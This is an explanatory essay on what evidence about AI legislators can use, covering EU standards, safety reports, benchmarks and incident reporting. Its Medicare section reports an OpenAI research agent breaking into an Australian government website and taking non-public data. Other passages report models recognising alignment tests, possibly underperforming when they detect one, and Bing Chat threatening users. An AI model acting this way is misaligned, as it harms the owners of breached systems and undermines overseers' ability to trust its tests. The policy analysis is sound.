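CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers the provider's quality management, meaning how the company organises and checks its work. A well-organised company can still sell an inaccurate program, so the standard does not help an inspector decide whether a 10% miss rate is acceptable. In October, the other standards were still in development, and the Commission had not requested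 any for general-purpose models. The Commission points developers of those models to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not create the same legal presumption.

People outside the standards bodies may find these choices difficult to follow. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make sure the process becomes more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters because a standard on accuracy would contain a judgment about fairness as well as a technical method, and applicants have an interest in that judgment.

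### Paperwork or a basis for enforcement?

Critics disagree about whether the Act requires too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the July amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly provided more time.

Other critics think the delay has weakened the Act. The rules will apply to a system released before they take effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could launch the hiring program in November 2027 and, without such a change, never have to write a technical file. If the program were intended for public authorities, the provider would have until August 2030 to comply. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this gives companies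 an incentive to release the riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations. That incentive should be weaker for software that needs frequent redesign to stay competitive.

Raposo's objection is strongest where nobody reads the file. A small provider could spend months documenting its design choices for an authority that never asks to see them, and applicants would benefit only if writing the file led the provider to notice a problem. This can happen, because a developer that has to report accuracy for older applicants must first test the program on them. Many developers who write voluntary model cards, by contrast, leave the section on limits empty.

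The file is also useful to an authority because it commits the provider to specific claims. If the provider signed a report of a 5% miss rate and a new test finds 20%, the authority can ask what went wrong, and the provider can't say it never promised any particular accuracy. Without a file, the authority would first have to find out what the provider had tested.

Official guidance can make technical files easier for providers to write and for inspectors to check. *Technical documentation guideline*, from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, explains the sections of the file and how long to keep it. A trial could show whether the files are worth the effort. An authority could give its inspectors twenty files and plant a flaw in half of them, such as test data that overlap with the training data. It could then count how many flaws the inspectors found from the file alone, and how many more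 when they could also run the program. If they found most of the flaws only by running the program, the authority should spend more of its budget on testing and ask providers for shorter files.

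## What evidence about AI legislators can use

A legislator writing a rule for hiring programs needs to know how often they reject good applicants, whether the problem is growing, and what causes it. The rule will apply to every program on the market and to ones nobody has built yet, so knowing why one program gave one applicant a score of 43 does not help much. An inspector can examine a single program using its technical file, but the legislator will probably never see the file for any of them.

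The cause of a fault matters especially because it determines which rule would work. Suppose three companies' programs all underrate people over 55. The first learned from managers' unfair ratings of older workers, the second had hardly any older people in its training data, and the third worked well until employers began using it for a different job. A law that requires a test on older applicants before the first sale might catch only the second. The first would pass if the test compared its scores with the same unfair ratings, and the third would pass because it still worked at the time.

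Examining one decision closely can reveal a cause like these, but only evidence from many systems can show whether it is common.

### Expert summaries

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started a series of reports to give policymakers a shared account of the science. The latest edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft, as did civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers made the final decisions about the text and recommend no particular policies, so legislators who disagree about regulation can still start from the same findings.

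The International AI Safety Report describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". A legislature that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is open about uncertainty but not always precise about it. Its executive summary states that it is plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Those outcomes cover almost every possibility, and the summary gives no odds for them. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66%. A legislator deciding how large a regulator to fund would want to know whether "plausible" means 5% or 40%. The new edition does draw on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make its scenarios more specific.

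The treatment of disagreement is more useful. On jobs, Computer Weekly reports, the writers present both the view that new jobs will offset the losses and the view that widespread use of AI would significantly reduce employment and wages. They add that early evidence suggests junior positions in fields such as writing and translation are most at risk. A legislator can act on that evidence without deciding which view is right, for instance by funding better statistics on junior translators.

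Despite its broader title, the 2026 edition covers only risks from the most capable general-purpose models. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition included. Someone drafting a law on credit scoring will find little in it, but that does not mean the experts consider credit scoring safe.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly, so the team publishes updates between editions, such as the November 2025 update on how companies and governments manage risks (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Legislators can compare the report's findings with those of a separate UN scientific panel, whose preliminary report of July 2026 is cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

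### Demonstrations at hearings

In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. The recording made it immediately clear that a machine can imitate a senator, but it gave no evidence of how often criminals clone voices, how many people fall for the fakes, or whether a new law would stop them.

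A demonstration is good evidence that something can happen. If a company tells a committee that its chatbot never gives instructions for making a weapon, one counterexample refutes the claim. But people usually prepare demonstrations in advance and show the attempt that worked. If a trick succeeds only 2% of the time, someone who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, and a committee shown only that success couldn't tell the trick from one that works every time. Legislators should therefore ask how many attempts failed and, as the judge did with Getty's watermarks, whether an ordinary user would ever type the same prompt.

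Demonstrations meant to reassure legislators deserve particular suspicion. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer once in 20 attempts still has a 77% chance of refusing five times in a row in front of a committee. The committee would learn more if an independent expert chose prompts the company had not seen and ran each one a few hundred times before the hearing.

### Test scores and trends

If researchers give many models the same test, legislators can compare the models and see whether newer ones do better. Predicting the next result is harder. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

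Suppose the earlier figure had been exactly 10 minutes, so that agents gained 20 minutes in a year to reach 30. If they keep gaining 20 minutes a year, they will reach 90 minutes after three more years, but if the figure keeps tripling every year, they will reach 13 and a half hours. Two measurements cannot show which forecast is better, and a law written for the first would work badly if the second came true.

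By December 2026, models were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But a model that reliably completes short tasks may also complete much longer ones some of the time, so this does not mean that the half-hour figure had grown to a day in ten months. A legislator who hears that AI can do "a day's work" should ask how often it succeeds.

Even an accurate test score may reveal little about risk in everyday use. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which benchmarks, or standard tests, cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk on their own. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also cites a study which found that many safety benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability. If a law rewarded high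 scores on such a benchmark, developers could comply by building more capable models.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this could hide dangerous abilities until after release. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This does not prove that suspicion made the model behave better, but it makes good behaviour in such a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A legislature should therefore not let a developer stop monitoring a model once it has passed.

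### Incident reports

Reports of real incidents avoid some of these problems, because they describe what a system did outside the laboratory. A detailed report can also identify the cause, but outsiders often depend on the company to write one. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of the decisions that led to it, so lawmakers and other developers could not learn from them.

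Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news stories, and journalists favour dramatic failures. When a hiring program wrongly rejects an applicant, she usually doesn't know it, so no journalist hears about her.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of risk. If agents cause 10 incidents in a million tasks one year and 40 in 10 million the next, incidents have quadrupled but the rate has fallen by more than half. Reports can rise because companies have started looking for incidents. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Without knowing how many tasks the agents did each month and how thoroughly OpenAI checked them, nobody can tell whether those two months were unusually bad.

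### The Medicare breach

An incident caused by one of OpenAI's agents shows what legislators can learn from a single case. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent, which was assigned to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models.

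Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
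| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The dates help show which rule would have shortened the delay. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it. If OpenAI discovered this one on 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the preceding eight weeks, when OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach, which it found only in a later review of billions of agent runs. To shorten that period, a law would have to make companies monitor their agents while the agents are running.

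The way OpenAI reported the problem also caused delay. It emailed an address where members of the public send security tips. It wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and that it had no evidence the model had accessed patient records. Technicians could use this to fix the website, but it did not prompt them to alert ministers quickly.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, an inquiry by the prime minister's department, calls the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, whose procedures suited attacks by malicious people but not a break-in by an agent doing research. Because officials were unsure how new this was, they did not consider the wider implications early on. A standard reporting form could help them do so, with plainly worded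 questions for the company about whether the system had gone beyond its task, which safeguards were off, and whether the same thing had happened elsewhere.

On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), companies would also have to report "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists security controls during development and deployment among the requirements.

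The controls during development address this breach most directly because the agent was internal. Checks that apply only to publicly released models would have missed it.

The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. It is unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law, so there may be a gap in the law. But OpenAI discovered the breach by searching its own records, and a company that fears prosecution for what it finds might search less carefully. US aviation law deals with a similar problem by sparing pilots a penalty for many unintentional violations if they report them promptly. Australia could likewise punish late reporting and poor monitoring more severely than an incident that a company finds and discloses itself.

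The breach changed the content of Australia's plans more than their timing. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) had said existing laws were the foundation for dealing with AI risks. By July, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, who did not yet know of the breach, were promising in *AI in Australia's interests* that parliament would pass AI standards early in 2027. These standards mainly concerned data centres' use of power and water, and artists' rights. The government added the regulator and the duty to report incidents to its plans after the breach.

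Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor. The breach still shows that an agent can break into a government system without anyone telling it to, and that the government may not hear about it for months. Mandatory reporting is a sensible response partly because it would help the government find out how often this happens, which a single breach does not show.

### Advice from parliament's own experts

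The US Congress once had its own office to analyse evidence about new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. It began work in 1974 and produced about 750 reports before Congress closed it in 1995. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans supervised the office, and its reports set out options without choosing between them.

The US Office of Technology Assessment's 1983 review of lie detectors would be a good model for work on AI. The office found some evidence that the machines worked when police questioned suspects about a particular crime, but very little evidence that they worked when employers screened staff. In 1988, Congress banned most private employers from using them for screening. A similar review of face recognition could assess searches through 100,000 photographs separately from comparisons with one suspect, instead of asking whether the technology works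 in general.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some technology assessment through a science and technology team it set up in 2019. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings, typically four pages long, and the European Parliament and the German Bundestag have their own technology assessment bodies. Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment often took more than a year over a report, which would be too slow for AI. Short briefings can keep up better but leave less room to examine how researchers got a result. In-house staff are probably most useful just before a hearing, when they can check a witness's figures and suggest questions.

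Stories can interest legislators about as much as expert information does. In a field experiment that Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff published in 2023, a think tank emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Emails containing a story attracted about as much interest as emails containing expert information, and both attracted more than an email about the think tank itself. The researchers measured interest by whether people clicked on links or signed up for a webinar, so the experiment does not show which kind of email would lead to better laws. It does suggest that an advocate with one striking incident can get as much attention as an expert with data, and a good adviser would give the legislator both the incident and the data.

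### How much evidence should come before a rule

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence has to be before a legislature acts. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. Their 2025 article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, adds that policy should help produce evidence.

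Casper and colleagues argue that if legislators must meet a high standard of evidence before they can require companies to disclose anything, they may never get that evidence, because the companies hold it. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because researchers study what is easy to measure and many have ties to the industry. The 2024 article did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta. Readers should have known this, though it does not make the argument wrong. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) makes a proposal that raises the same concern about industry ties. NeurIPS is a leading AI research conference, and in 2023 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers there.

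Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill alongside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and the passages are hard to tell apart. But by 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so people who asked for more proof were dismissing strong evidence. Comparable evidence does not yet exist for some risks of future AI systems.

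Their example of the space shuttle *Challenger* fits these risks better. *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, and the whole shuttle fleet's 24 successful flights were compatible with a rate as high as 12%. Engineers had warned about the seals that failed, but the good record made their warnings easier to dismiss. A legislator who hears that no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe should ask how many systems have had the ability and the opportunity to cause one.

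The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different rules in mind. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence for rules that commit a country to an expensive policy. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that make companies study and disclose risks, which cost less and are easier to reverse. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the 2024 bill because he wanted a more empirical approach, but a year later he signed SB 53, which relies largely on disclosure.

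The evidence needed to pass a rule should depend on the rule, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. Requiring companies to report incidents, at a cost to them of $10 million a year, would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Banning more powerful models, at a cost of $10 billion a year, would have to reduce it by 10 percentage points. Legislators could reasonably pass the reporting rule after one incident like the Medicare breach, but they would need much stronger evidence for the ban.

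The main disagreement is over whether to impose expensive rules to prevent a disaster that has never happened. A legislature could partly avoid this dispute by deciding in advance which findings would trigger a stricter rule, such as independent testers finding that a model can break into hospital networks without help. Both sides could then debate the trigger before either knew the test result. But the rule might come too late if the model performed below its ability because it detected the test, so the legislature should also let incidents and internal company records trigger the rule.
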